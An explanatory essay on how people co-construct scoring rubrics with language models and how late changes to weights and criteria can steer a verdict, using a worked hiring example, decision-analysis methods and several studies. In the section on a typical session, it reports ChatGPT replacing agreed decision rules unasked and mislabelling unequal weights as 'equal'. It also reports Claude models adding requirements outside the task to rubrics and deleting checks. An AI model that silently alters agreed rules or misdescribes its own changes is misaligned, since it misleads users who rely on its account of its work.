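# Steering conclusions by co-constructing evaluation rubrics with a language model

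## Rubrics, weights and verdicts, and how people write them with a model

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging options, with weights and a rule for combining the scores. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays, hiring panels to compare candidates, and purchasing departments to rank suppliers. Many people now write their rubrics with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In this process, called co-construction, the person describes the decision, the model suggests criteria and weights, and the two revise the draft over several turns.

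Co-constructing a rubric with a language model can improve it, because a first draft usually misses something. It also lets a person keep revising until their favourite option wins. Steering means changing a rubric because of the verdict it gives, and people can do it without being aware of it. A change counts as refinement if the reason for it would hold whichever option it helped. The evidence on steering is scattered across decision analysis, psychology and tests of language models, and much of it comes from studies of other questions.

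### The parts of a rubric

A criterion is one respect in which options can be better or worse, such as technical skill. A score is a number for how well an option does on one criterion. A weight is the share of the total score that a criterion counts for, and the weights sum to 1. The usual rule for combining them is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

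S(option) = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Take a hiring decision with three candidates, each scored from 0 to 10.

| | Technical skill (weight 0.5) | Experience (weight 0.3) | Communication (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 4 | 7.4 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 |
| Cal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

The verdict is the rubric's final result, either which option wins or whether an option passes. Here Ana wins. The margin is one option's total minus its rival's, so Ana's margin over Ben is 1.3. Weighting the differences in their scores (+4, +1 and −5) gives the same figure: 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.3. Ben leads only on communication, so anything that makes communication count for more will narrow Ana's margin.

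The user in this example hopes Ben will be chosen, perhaps because they once worked together or the interview went well. The model may or may not know about this preference.

Criteria and scores without weights often leave the winner open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two replies answer someone who asks how to get to campus. One reply names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within twelve words. The rubric lists four criteria without weights, and each reply passes the two that the other fails. If the first two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes the second reply win by the same margin.

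A threshold turns a score into a pass or a fail, and it can apply to the total or to a single criterion. If the pass mark is 6.5 on the total, only Ana passes. If it is 5 on every criterion, Ana fails because of the 4 for communication, while Ben and Cal pass. Komarla and Szymanski (2026) ask for both kinds of threshold in *MERCI Cards*, a framework for deciding when an AI system is ready for use in fields such as criminal justice. They argue that a threshold on the average alone would let through a system that fails on one dimension. This is a sound reason, but someone who wanted to reject Ana could give it too.

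The scores can come from an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares options, usually under a rubric. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, distinguish direct assessment, in which the judge rates each option on a scale, from pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two. The hiring example uses direct assessment. In an ordinary chat, the same model may help write the rubric and then judge options under it, so a change to the rubric's wording can change the scores moments later.

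### A typical session

In June 2025, the decision analysts Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič played an ordinary buyer in parallel chats with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes these sessions stage by stage. The analysts first asked for criteria for choosing an electric car in Slovenia for up to 35,000 euros, and DeepSeek returned eight groups, from range and charging speed to resale value. In later stages, the chatbots turned criteria into graded scales, arranged them in a tree, suggested rules for combining them, found cars for sale and rated them.

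The analysts considered the list of criteria the most valuable part, a starting point that can save days or weeks of work. They trusted the preferences less. A model's suggested rules generalise from the many sources in its training data, so a buyer who wants something else has to ask for it, for instance by telling the chatbot to give some attribute more weight. Such a request is legitimate, but it is also enough to steer the conclusion.

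In the hiring example, the user might paste in three applications and ask for a scoring sheet. The model proposes the three criteria, the starting weights and the scores in the table, which put Ana first. The user objects that the job involves a lot of contact with clients, so communication should matter more. The model agrees and changes the weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Ana's score falls to 6.9, Ben's rises to 6.5 and Cal's stays at 6.0.

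The user then remarks that years in a back office are hardly experience for this post. The model rewrites the criterion as "experience with clients" and rescores everyone. On that criterion, Ana drops from 7 to 5, Ben rises from 6 to 7, and Cal stays at 6. Ben now leads Ana overall by 6.8 to 6.3. The user asks for a clean copy.

Both objections could be true, and both could have come to mind only because Ana was ahead. Two modest changes were enough here, and sometimes one is enough.

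The user and the model can each propose any of the following changes at any turn.

| What changes | Example | How the proposal tends to arise |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Add knowledge of the sector, or drop experience | The model drafts a list; the user adds and deletes |
| Weights | Communication goes from 0.2 to 0.3 | The user says what matters more; the model picks the number |
| Wording | "Experience" becomes "experience with clients" | The user gives the idea; the model writes the text |
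| Thresholds | A minimum of 5 on every criterion | Either side suggests a cut-off |
| Scores | Ana's communication goes from 4 to 6 | The user disputes a score; the model looks again |

The person and the model often each decide part of a single change to a rubric. If the person says "Communication should matter more" without saying how much, the model chooses the weight, and whether it chooses 0.25 or 0.4 can decide who gets the job.

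The model sometimes makes changes that nobody asked for, so a verdict that changes during a chat may not have changed because the user pushed it. Bohanec and colleagues found that attributes, scales, rules and the method of evaluation could shift from one prompt to the next. In the car session, ChatGPT replaced the agreed decision rules with a weighted average and described weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 as "simple equal weights". In another session, it gave a weighted total of 3.15 instead of 3.2, an error half the size of the starting margin between Ben and Cal. These chatbots date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better.

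### Software that supports the work

Several research systems provide a dedicated interface for this kind of session. In IBM's EvalAssist, an engineer writes a criterion for an LLM judge and enters sample outputs, optionally with the result expected for each. The software runs the judge and shows its results and explanations next to the expected results. Ashktorab and colleagues watched 15 practitioners run 131 evaluations this way. In direct assessment, the most common revision was making a definition more specific (37%), followed by switching to a different judge model (18%). Some participants changed their expected results partway through because the judge's explanation persuaded them.

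This loop makes sense for tuning a judge, because the engineer already knows the right answers to the samples and revises the criterion until the judge reproduces them. In a hiring decision, however, the rubric is supposed to determine the right answer, so a user who revises it until the result matches the one they expected has learned nothing about the candidates.

The EvalAssist study also shows that people can interpret the same word in different ways. When asked to judge whether a party invitation was inclusive, some participants required it to mention every culture's holidays and others required it to mention none. One participant took inclusiveness to be about money and checked that the gift exchange stayed within a 40-dollar budget.

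A second system, *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), covers both writing a rubric and applying it to a text. The model recommends criteria and describes the levels of performance for each, while the user edits the wording, the cut-offs between levels and the weights. When the user accepts the model's improved rubric, it completely replaces the old one. To keep the interface simple, the designers chose to track changes to the essay but not to the rubric. In a trial with six people, who averaged 1.9 rounds of revision, the texts' scores rose by 10.5 points out of 100 between the first round and the last. Participants could change both the text and the rubric, so that figure combines better writing with changes in how the writing was scored.

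Other systems take their weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a decision-analysis method that derives them from pairwise comparisons of criteria. The decision-maker says how many times more important one criterion is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose technical skill is judged twice as important as experience and three times as important as communication, and experience twice as important as communication. AHP turns these judgments into weights of about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, close to the starting weights in the example. The judgments are slightly inconsistent, because if technical skill is twice as important as experience, and experience twice as important as communication, technical skill should be four times as important as communication, not three. AHP measures this inconsistency with a consistency ratio, which is about 0.01 here and should stay below 0.1.

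A model can run the whole procedure. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026), a model generates criteria from the question and the options, compares the criteria in pairs to obtain weights, and then ranks the options by weighted sum. It does this over several turns, each building on its earlier answers. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a collection of documents instead. Its software groups passages into a tree of criteria, several copies of a model compare the criteria, and a "leader" copy can impose conditions such as "Safety should be significantly more important than Cost". *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026) describes further work in which models supply the weights or ratings that human experts used to give. A person who only types in the question can do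 little to steer such a system except run it again.

*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group as Doc2AHP, brings the user back into the process. A model drafts an AHP tree for choosing among products, and the user then adds criteria found in customer reviews, deletes others and changes the weights. In one case study, a head of procurement was choosing printers for remote staff. The first draft had 15 detailed criteria but covered only 59.1% of the review material. Many of the remaining reviews complained of clogged printheads, so the user added a criterion for printhead reliability, and the second-placed printer immediately moved into first place. The user stopped after 13 rounds, when the top three no longer changed. Nothing suggests that this user had a favourite, and the reviews gave a real reason for the new criterion. But the user could see the ranking throughout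 and used it to help decide when to stop.

CritLens also lets users set weights by dragging a bar. The software then searches for pairwise comparisons that yield weights close to the target and pass the consistency test. In ordinary AHP, people make the comparisons first and base the weights on them. When the weights are set first, a low consistency ratio doesn't show that anyone made those comparisons.

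### What the finished rubric leaves out

A finished rubric looks impartial, but it doesn't show how its criteria and weights were reached. A colleague who checks Ben's 6.8 against Ana's 6.3 will find named criteria, stated weights and a correct sum. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, argue that when models supply options, criteria and scores to a fixed procedure such as a weighted sum, the result is a set of "transparent, auditable decision traces". That is true of the arithmetic, but the table doesn't show that the weight on communication changed from 0.2 once Ana was ahead, that experience was defined more narrowly a turn later, or that the objections stopped once Ben was in front. The CritLens decision report also leaves out this history. It contains a summary, the ranking, the weights, a comparison of the top two options and quotations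 from reviews, but the 13 rounds appear only in a separate panel of the interface. Komarla and Szymanski, in whose framework experts are expected to revise weights in light of the previous round's scores, want every change of weight recorded with its reason, so that a later reader can tell a stated priority from "unexplained retuning". Without such a record, a colleague sees only the final version and may be unable to tell whether the rubric was refined or steered, because both can produce the same wording.

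## Refining criteria and steering them: where the difference lies

Refinement and steering differ in why the person changed the criteria. The timing of a change isn't enough to tell them apart, because people with no favourite also rewrite their criteria once they see what they are judging, and they are often right to.

### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for any change in a person's criteria that comes from seeing the things they judge. The term implies no fault. The researchers noticed the drift while testing EvalGen, a tool for developers who want automatic checks on a language model's output.

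In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests pass-or-fail criteria based on the developer's prompt, and the developer edits them. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a test for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. While these run, the developer marks sample outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each test that best matches the marks. A final screen shows how many bad outputs the chosen tests catch and how many good ones they wrongly fail.

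The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that picks criteria without human help, and found that human input clearly helped on one of two tasks. On product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four tests, while SPADE caught 49% with nine, and both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, both caught 33% of the bad outputs, EvalGen with three tests and SPADE with five.

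Nine practitioners who had built on language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The standard task was to check a model that extracted up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence. The model was not supposed to extract hashtags. Most participants started from suggested criteria, but two graded some outputs first.

Five of the nine participants added criteria when they met a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by failing any output in which some extracted item was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another saw that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to work out whether the ban on hashtags covered that.

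Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but find their criteria by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Grading first helped, but people still kept refining their criteria and went back to change earlier grades. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since new outputs keep raising new questions, much as new cases do in a court. A study of nine experienced developers doing one short task can't establish that, but it is plausible.

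Nothing in the study suggests that these participants wanted particular outputs to pass. It is therefore good evidence that people change their criteria even without a preferred result, but poor evidence about what they do when they have one. Even so, the proper-noun rule shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell refining from steering. The participants may have loosened the rule because the first version was too strict, or to match what the model was already producing.

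### Experts, lay users and models

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift outside software development. Ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers), ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria for a chatbot's answers about nutrition or algebra. They wrote a first set from the question alone, then read three answers and revised the set or added to it.

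Reading the answers changed what people thought to ask for. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them. The experts wrote no criteria about visual layout before reading the answers, but wrote an average of 1.4 in nutrition and 1.8 in maths afterwards. Lay users mostly reacted to gaps and unclear presentation.

The models' new criteria mostly described what the answers already contained. After one model was given answers that multiplied both sides of an equation by 4, it produced a criterion requiring that step. Another model's criterion required a breakdown of the next steps in a solution, whereas a teacher wanted the hint to give only the first step so that the student could do the rest. These were 2024 models with minimal instructions, and newer ones may be more critical. The risk still matters because a model that derives criteria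 from the option it is given will tend to rate that option favorably.

The researchers ask whether they were seeing drift or overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting the examples at hand so closely that the result fails on new ones. They propose a staged evaluation. Experts would write criteria before seeing any output and return later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users would contribute during ordinary usability tests, and models would supply basic checks from the prompt alone. The researchers have not yet tried this workflow or tested whose criteria lead to more reliable scores.

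Criteria also drift over longer periods. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a teaching chatbot, and saw developers and teaching experts introduce, revise and retire criteria.

Sometimes people decide on a score before they have a criterion for it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, in which a user can drag an item to a new score and the software reworks its scoring to fit. One of the eight domain experts who tried it found a lease with a penalty of 100,000 for each calendar day, told the software to give all such leases the lowest score, and accepted the rule it wrote. The paper calls this "steering" in the neutral sense of controlling the software.

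The lease reader had a reason, and the rule then applied to every other lease. The user in the hiring example could also drag Ben to the top and accept whatever rule put him there. The software would produce a tidy rule in both cases, which is why Chopra and colleagues warn of "a false sense of objectivity".

### Why people should sometimes revise

Philosophers have defended going back and forth like this. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's general principles and judgments about particular cases fit together, after each has been adjusted in light of the other. If a principle condemns something that seems plainly fair, either the principle or the judgment may be wrong. Nelson Goodman had earlier justified the rules of inductive logic in the same way.

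A rubric is a set of small principles, and "Ana would struggle in front of clients" is a judgment about a case. When the total contradicts the judgment, changing the weights is legitimate, but the user must also be open to revising the judgment. Someone who revises the weights five times and never reconsiders their judgment of Ben is adjusting only the principles. Rawls also set aside judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer, as does a user who hopes to work with an old friend again.

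Psychological research on constructed preferences offers a different reason to expect revision. It suggests that people often have no ready-made weights and work out what they want while choosing. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a small chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

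Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one, because they could tell that 10,000 entries was not many.

So a weight of 0.2 for communication, set before anyone has read an application, may be no closer to what the user wants than a weight of 0.3 set afterwards. The same research also gives reason for caution, because preferences that form during the choice can be shaped by a candidate the user already likes or by the weights the model happened to suggest.

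Seeing cases can also expose plain gaps in a rubric. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a Total column in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the others. A rubric that checks for the column, the sums and the untouched sheets looks complete until two attempts pass it, one with formulas and the other with pasted numbers. Only the formulas will update when the figures change.

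Their software compares attempts like these and repairs the rubric. In a test on spreadsheet tasks, its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, while rubrics that a model wrote without seeing any attempt passed 42.6%. The software also had access to a reference solution, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from seeing attempts. In a separate version that used attempts from three different models, AI reviewers judged 11 of 19 repairs to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made, which is the proper-noun worry raised earlier.

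The best evidence that criteria found this way can be good comes from training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a small model and added criteria to its rubrics during training. A second model compared pairs of responses and wrote criteria for differences that the existing rubric missed. The trained model won 55.0% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a public test of following instructions, compared with 46.4% after training with fixed human-written rubrics. AlpacaEval provided an outside check on the new criteria, which the user choosing between Ana and Ben lacks, at least until the chosen candidate has been in the job for a while.

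### A counterfactual definition of steering

A late change to the criteria is refinement if the person would have made it even if it had hurt their favourite. Otherwise, it is steering.

Applying this test means keeping the reason for the change fixed and altering only who benefits. Suppose Ana had the 9 for communication and Ben the 4. The job would still involve a lot of contact with clients, so the reason for giving communication more weight would be equally true. A user who would still have asked for that change is refining the rubric, and one who would have let the matter drop is steering it. Rawls had a similar aim with his veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will hold in it.

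Some steering is deliberate, as when the user knows that Ben is behind and tries out weights until he isn't. But another user may sincerely believe that communication always mattered this much, and be wrong about what they would have done had it helped Ana. Both are steering because neither would have chosen these weights in that case, so steering doesn't imply dishonesty. Because people can be wrong about this, asking them can't establish whether they steered. Psychologists have instead run experiments that vary which candidate has which strengths, and a similar comparison across conversations could measure steering with a model.

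A model's unrequested changes can also shift a rubric towards the model's own standard of quality. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had Claude models review rubrics for gaps and ambiguities in four successive rounds. The rubrics were checklists for grading reports on security flaws in 12 synthetic cloud systems, and a report had to meet every item to pass. Under the original hand-written checklists, 97% of correct reports passed. After four rounds of review by Claude Opus, only 6% passed in one run and 11% in another.

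Opus had added requirements that weren't in the task, above all that a report should recommend a fix. Each requirement looks sensible alone, but small errors compound when a report must pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct reports pass all ten.

The drift could also make a rubric too lenient. Asgari and colleagues started a second series from checklists that a model had improved after seeing 36 labelled reports. The checklists included an open question about whether a report had left out any other real weakness. Opus deleted that question in nearly every system, in one case calling it "vague". The share of unexpected omissions that the checklists caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other.

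The main task was synthetic and every reviser was a Claude model, but the pattern also appeared with texts that people had labelled. In a set of question-answering and summarisation responses, one round of review reduced the pass rate for faithful responses from 71% to 46%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other, but not with people.

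In the hiring chat, the user could exploit this drift without proposing any changes. They could ask the model to tidy up the rubric, accept the new draft if Ben gains, and ask for another if he loses. The counterfactual then applies to the user's decision to accept the draft. Would they have kept it if it had put Ana further ahead?

### The case against late changes

It is tempting to treat any change made after seeing the options as suspect. The argument for doing so has five steps:

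1. People who change a rubric after seeing the options can tell which option the change will help.
2. If they have a favourite, they accept changes that help it more readily than changes that hurt it.
3. So the rubric ends up leaning towards the favourite, whether or not it is the best option.
4. When a rubric leans towards an option, that option's win is weak evidence that it is the best.
5. So a verdict from a rubric that someone changed after seeing the options deserves little trust.

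A user can know the options without knowing how a change to the rubric would affect them. The user can usually see who gains when there are three candidates and a running total, but this is much harder with a hundred applications. People can also get the benefit of seeing cases without seeing the ones they have to decide, for example by trying the rubric on last year's applicants.

Experiments on hiring criteria give some support to the claim about readiness to accept. The claim applies only to users who have a favourite, and not everyone starts with one. A user may acquire one along the way, perhaps because the model's first table ranks someone first.

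Describing the revisions as "leaning" assumes that the first draft was balanced. In the hiring example, the starting weights came from a model that knew little about the job. If they undervalued contact with clients, honest corrections would all help Ben. So a run of changes in one direction should make a colleague curious, but it doesn't prove steering.

The point about weak evidence is the strongest part of the argument, and some invented figures show how much it matters. Suppose a rubric that no one has steered puts Ben first 80% of the time when he is the best candidate and 30% of the time when he isn't. His win then multiplies the odds that he is the best by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Now suppose the user has a 50% chance of finding a revision that makes Ben win whenever he comes out behind. His chances of winning rise to 90% when he is the best and 65% when he isn't, so his win multiplies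 the odds by about 1.4. If the user always finds such a revision, Ben wins every time, and his win is no evidence that he is the best.

Still, the conclusion is too broad, because a reason can be valid regardless of who thought of it. A colleague can check the job description and confirm that the post involves clients. The user's motives matter much more when there is no document to check, as with the choice to weight communication at 0.3 rather than 0.25. A rubric that nobody changed isn't automatically better either, since it may have a gap that only a real case reveals. When a change comes late, there is good reason to ask what justifies it, and the harder the justification is to check, the more the timing should count against the change.

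### Hard cases

Suppose the user remembers, after seeing the first totals, that the law requires a licence for this post. Ben has one and Ana doesn't. The requirement belongs in the rubric as a threshold, and most people would have added it even if Ben were the one without a licence. If this user would not have mentioned it in that case, adding it was steering by the definition above, but it was still correct. It is sensible to keep the requirement and examine the user's other changes more closely.

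A more awkward case arises when a user finds a good reason only because they went looking for one. The user reads Ana's application three times in search of a weakness and notices that she has never managed a budget. The job includes managing one, so the reason is sound and would hold whichever candidate it helped. But if Ana had been the favourite, the user would not have searched, and the rubric would not include this criterion. The change looks like refinement, even though the search that produced it was steered. Deleting the criterion would discard a valid consideration, so it is better to score Ben on budgets too, and then to look just as hard for a missing criterion that would help Ana. Reviewers of the rubric should therefore ask which changes the user never looked for.

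The user may come out of the interview with a gut preference for Ben that they can't yet explain. It may reflect something the rubric missed, such as the questions he asked about a client's problem, or it may reflect a shared home town. The counterfactual needs some care here, because the preference may come from the very quality that the user now wants to add. The test is to imagine that Ana had asked those questions and Ben had not. If the user would then have preferred Ana, the new criterion expresses what they value, but if they would still have preferred Ben, it is a pretext for a preference that has another source.

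If the user can name the quality that makes them prefer Ben, they can score all three candidates on it. If they can't, it would be better to write "I prefer Ben, for reasons I can't state" beside the total than to raise the weight on communication until Ben has the highest total. Changing the weight would make a hunch look like a calculation, and it would also reward other good communicators for a quality they may not have.

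Suppose someone is using a rubric to choose a sofa for their own flat. The grey sofa scores highest, they feel disappointed, and they raise the weight on colour until the green one wins. This is steering, because they changed the rubric in response to its result, but it seems harmless. Nobody else relies on the result, and they learned something about what they want from their disappointment. Their only mistake would be to treat the final score as independent confirmation that the green sofa was the better buy. If a flatmate is paying half, however, the score also serves to persuade the flatmate, who has a fair claim to know that the grey sofa ranked first until the weights changed.

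## Which verdicts a change of weights or criteria can reach

A user who wants Ben to win still needs a rubric that puts him first, and the candidates' scores limit which rubrics do. With the scores fixed, simple algebra shows how far the weights must move for Ben to overtake Ana, and that no weights can put Cal first. Changing the criteria gives the user much more freedom.

### The smallest shift that changes the winner

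If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on technical skill, experience and communication, Ana's margin over Ben is

4w₁ + w₂ − 5w₃

At the starting weights of 0.5 for technical skill, 0.3 for experience and 0.2 for communication, Ana leads Ben by 1.3 points. The weights must sum to 1, so communication can gain weight only if another criterion loses it. Taking the weight from technical skill helps Ben most. Ana scores 4 points higher than Ben on technical skill and 5 points lower on communication, so each 0.01 of weight moved from the first to the second reduces her lead by 0.09. A shift of 1.3/9, or about 0.144, therefore produces a tie, with weights of about 0.356, 0.3 and 0.344. Taking the weight from experience instead would require a shift of 1.3/6, or about 0.217.

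The same calculation works for any two options. To produce a tie, the weight shifted must be at least the leader's overall margin divided by the difference between its largest and smallest advantages on individual criteria, counting a deficit as a negative advantage.

A shift of 0.144 raises the weight on communication by nearly three quarters, and a colleague who saw both versions would probably ask why. In the chat described earlier, the user never shifted that much weight. The first objection led to a shift of 0.1, which cut Ana's margin to 0.4, and rewording the experience criterion removed the rest. If the user had reworded that criterion first, the rewording alone would have cut the margin to 0.4, and a shift of about 0.044 would have been enough to erase it.

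Even equal weights, which many people would call neutral, affect the verdict here. They produce an exact tie because Ana and Ben each have 20 points in total.

### Options that no weights can put first

Suppose the user prefers Cal. Moving 0.28 of weight from technical skill to communication brings Ana down to Cal's total of 6.0, but by then Ben has 7.2. Moving the weight back puts Ana in front again.

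Averaging Ana's and Ben's scores on each criterion shows why this keeps happening. The averages are 7 for technical skill, 6.5 for experience and 6.5 for communication, while Cal has 6 on all three. So under any weights, the average of Ana's and Ben's totals is higher than Cal's total, which means at least one of them beats Cal. This is easy to miss in the table of scores because neither Ana nor Ben beats Cal on every criterion.

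Decision analysts call an option potentially optimal if some permissible weights would make it the best. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Gordon Hazen, 1986) examines this idea alongside dominance, in which one option is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one. A mixture of options is a weighted average of their scores, like the equal mixture of Ana and Ben above. Under a weighted sum, an option can win outright for some weights exactly when every mixture of its rivals scores lower than it on at least one criterion.

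A linear program, which finds the best value of a quantity subject to linear conditions, can check this for any option c:

maximise ε
subject to Σⱼ wⱼ(s_cj − s_kj) ≥ ε for every rival k,
Σⱼ wⱼ = 1 and every wⱼ ≥ 0

Here s_cj is the score of option c on criterion j. The program finds the weights that maximize ε, c's smallest margin over any rival. If the maximum ε is positive, c wins outright under the weights the program returns. If it is zero, c can at best tie for first place, and if it is negative, c cannot even tie.

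For Ben, the best ε is 3, with all the weight on communication. For Cal it is −0.5, with no weight on technical skill, 5/6 on experience and 1/6 on communication. Ana and Ben both score 6.5 at those weights. An equal mixture of Ana and Ben beats Cal by at least half a point on every criterion. The duality theorem guarantees that Cal's best weights and the strongest mixture against Cal give the same gap, here half a point.

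A user can add conditions to the program, such as a minimum weight for each criterion, to exclude weights that would look absurd, such as putting all the weight on communication in a hiring rubric. *Multiple objective linear programming over the probability simplex* (2024) proves that if no mixture improves on an option, some set of weights, all above zero, makes that option the sole winner.

*Synthesizing Scoring Functions for Rankings Using Symbolic Gradient Descent* (2024) presents a method that takes a whole ranking and finds the weights that reproduce it most closely, within limits the user sets. This could help uncover what an expert values, but it could equally supply a rationale for a ranking that someone had already decided on. A chatbot that can run code could probably do the same for three candidates in one turn.

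### How many weightings favour each candidate

The linear program shows whether an option can win, but not whether it wins under half of all weightings or only under a rare combination. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) measures how often an option wins as the weights vary. As *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) describes it, the software draws a set of weights at random, ranks the options, and repeats this many times. An option's rank acceptability index is the share of draws in which it takes a given place.

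With three criteria, geometry gives the exact share of weightings under which each person wins. Each weighting is a point in a triangle with one corner for each criterion. Ana and Ben tie along a line that cuts off the communication corner. Measured from that corner, the line crosses one side 5/9 of the way along and the other 5/6. Ben wins in the cut-off corner, which covers 5/9 × 5/6 = 25/54 of the triangle, or about 46%, and Ana wins in the remaining 54%. Cal never comes first, but comes second under about 52% of weightings.

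SMAA also reports a central weight vector for each option, which is the average of all the weightings that put it first. Communication has a weight of about 0.54 in Ben's vector and 0.16 in Ana's. A colleague could use these figures to ask the user whether the job really depends more on communication than on the other two criteria combined. A third measure, the confidence factor, is the probability that an option comes first at its own central weights. It is useful when the scores are also uncertain, as they may be when they come from an LLM judge.

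Ben's 46% share is based on treating every weighting as equally likely. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) uses a slightly different convention, sampling directions on a sphere, which would give Ben 48%. Ruling out some weightings changes the result far more. If technical skill must count for at least as much as communication, Ben's share falls from 46% to under 4%. If the user also insists that experience ranks between the two, Ben cannot win and ties only when the weights are equal. So a user who sincerely held the first draft's order of importance could not make Ben win by adjusting the weights within that order.

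Changing the scores also changes the share of weightings that put a candidate first. After "experience" becomes "experience with clients" and the model rescores everyone, Ben wins with 70% of weightings. A colleague who tested only the finished rubric would find Ben's lead fairly robust, because the scores would already include the change that made it robust.

The analyst can also narrow the range of possible weights by asking people to compare options. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, observe that most people can say which of two films they prefer but would struggle to say how much the director or costume designer matters. Each comparison rules out the weights that contradict it. Comparing last year's applicants is a sensible way to learn what a user values. But if the user compares the current applicants, "I prefer Ben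 to Ana" rules out every weighting under which Ana beats Ben, so the calculation can only repeat that preference.

Uncertainty about the weights remains when a model supplies them. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had language models rate how much patients' waiting time, providers' idle time and overtime should count when a clinic schedules appointments. The researchers compared the schedule that was best at the average weights with the one that performed best in the worst case across a plausible range of weights. The two differed in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 5 of 6 similar comparisons for an emergency department. Some of the difference arises because planning for the worst case is more cautious, but the results still suggest that a model's average weights often can't settle a decision by themselves.

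### Giving every option its best weights

Someone who steers towards Ben looks for the weights that suit Ben. A method called "benefit of the doubt" does the same for each option. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, solves a separate linear program for each organisation to find its most favourable weights. No organisation may score above 1 under those weights. Melyn and Moesen first proposed the approach for comparing countries' macroeconomic performance.

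In the hiring example, Ana and Ben both score 1 and Cal scores about 0.92. These scores can't help the user choose between Ana and Ben, because the method judges each by different weights. Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, make the same objection to using the method to compare countries. The method is more useful for answering a complaint from Cal that the weights were to blame, because Cal scores below another candidate even with the weights that suit Cal best.

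### Changing the criteria, scales and cut-offs

The limits on Cal disappear once the user can add a criterion. Suppose the user adds knowledge of the sector, on which Ana scores 2, Ben 3 and Cal 10. If the new criterion has weight v and the old weights shrink in proportion, the totals are:

Ana: 7.4(1 − v) + 2v
Ben: 6.1(1 − v) + 3v
Cal: 6.0(1 − v) + 10v

Cal ties with Ana when v is 1.4/9.4, so Cal wins once the criterion carries about 15% of the weight. In general, an option that trails the leader by m on the old criteria and leads by D on the new one passes the leader when the new criterion's weight exceeds m/(m + D). A user who keeps asking a model for more criteria may soon get one that favours Cal.

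Dropping a criterion can also change who ranks first. If technical skill is dropped and the other two weights grow in proportion, Ben beats Ana by 7.2 to 5.8. Dropping either of the other criteria leaves Ana first.

Splitting a criterion is less conspicuous. Suppose the model replaces communication with writing, speaking and listening, and each candidate keeps their old communication score on all three. If each part gets the old weight of 0.2, the weights sum to 1.4. Dividing every weight by 1.4 brings the sum back to 1, but communication now has a total weight of 0.43, and Ben wins by 0.5. A split can easily add weight like this by accident. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people gave a criterion more total weight when they saw it broken into parts.

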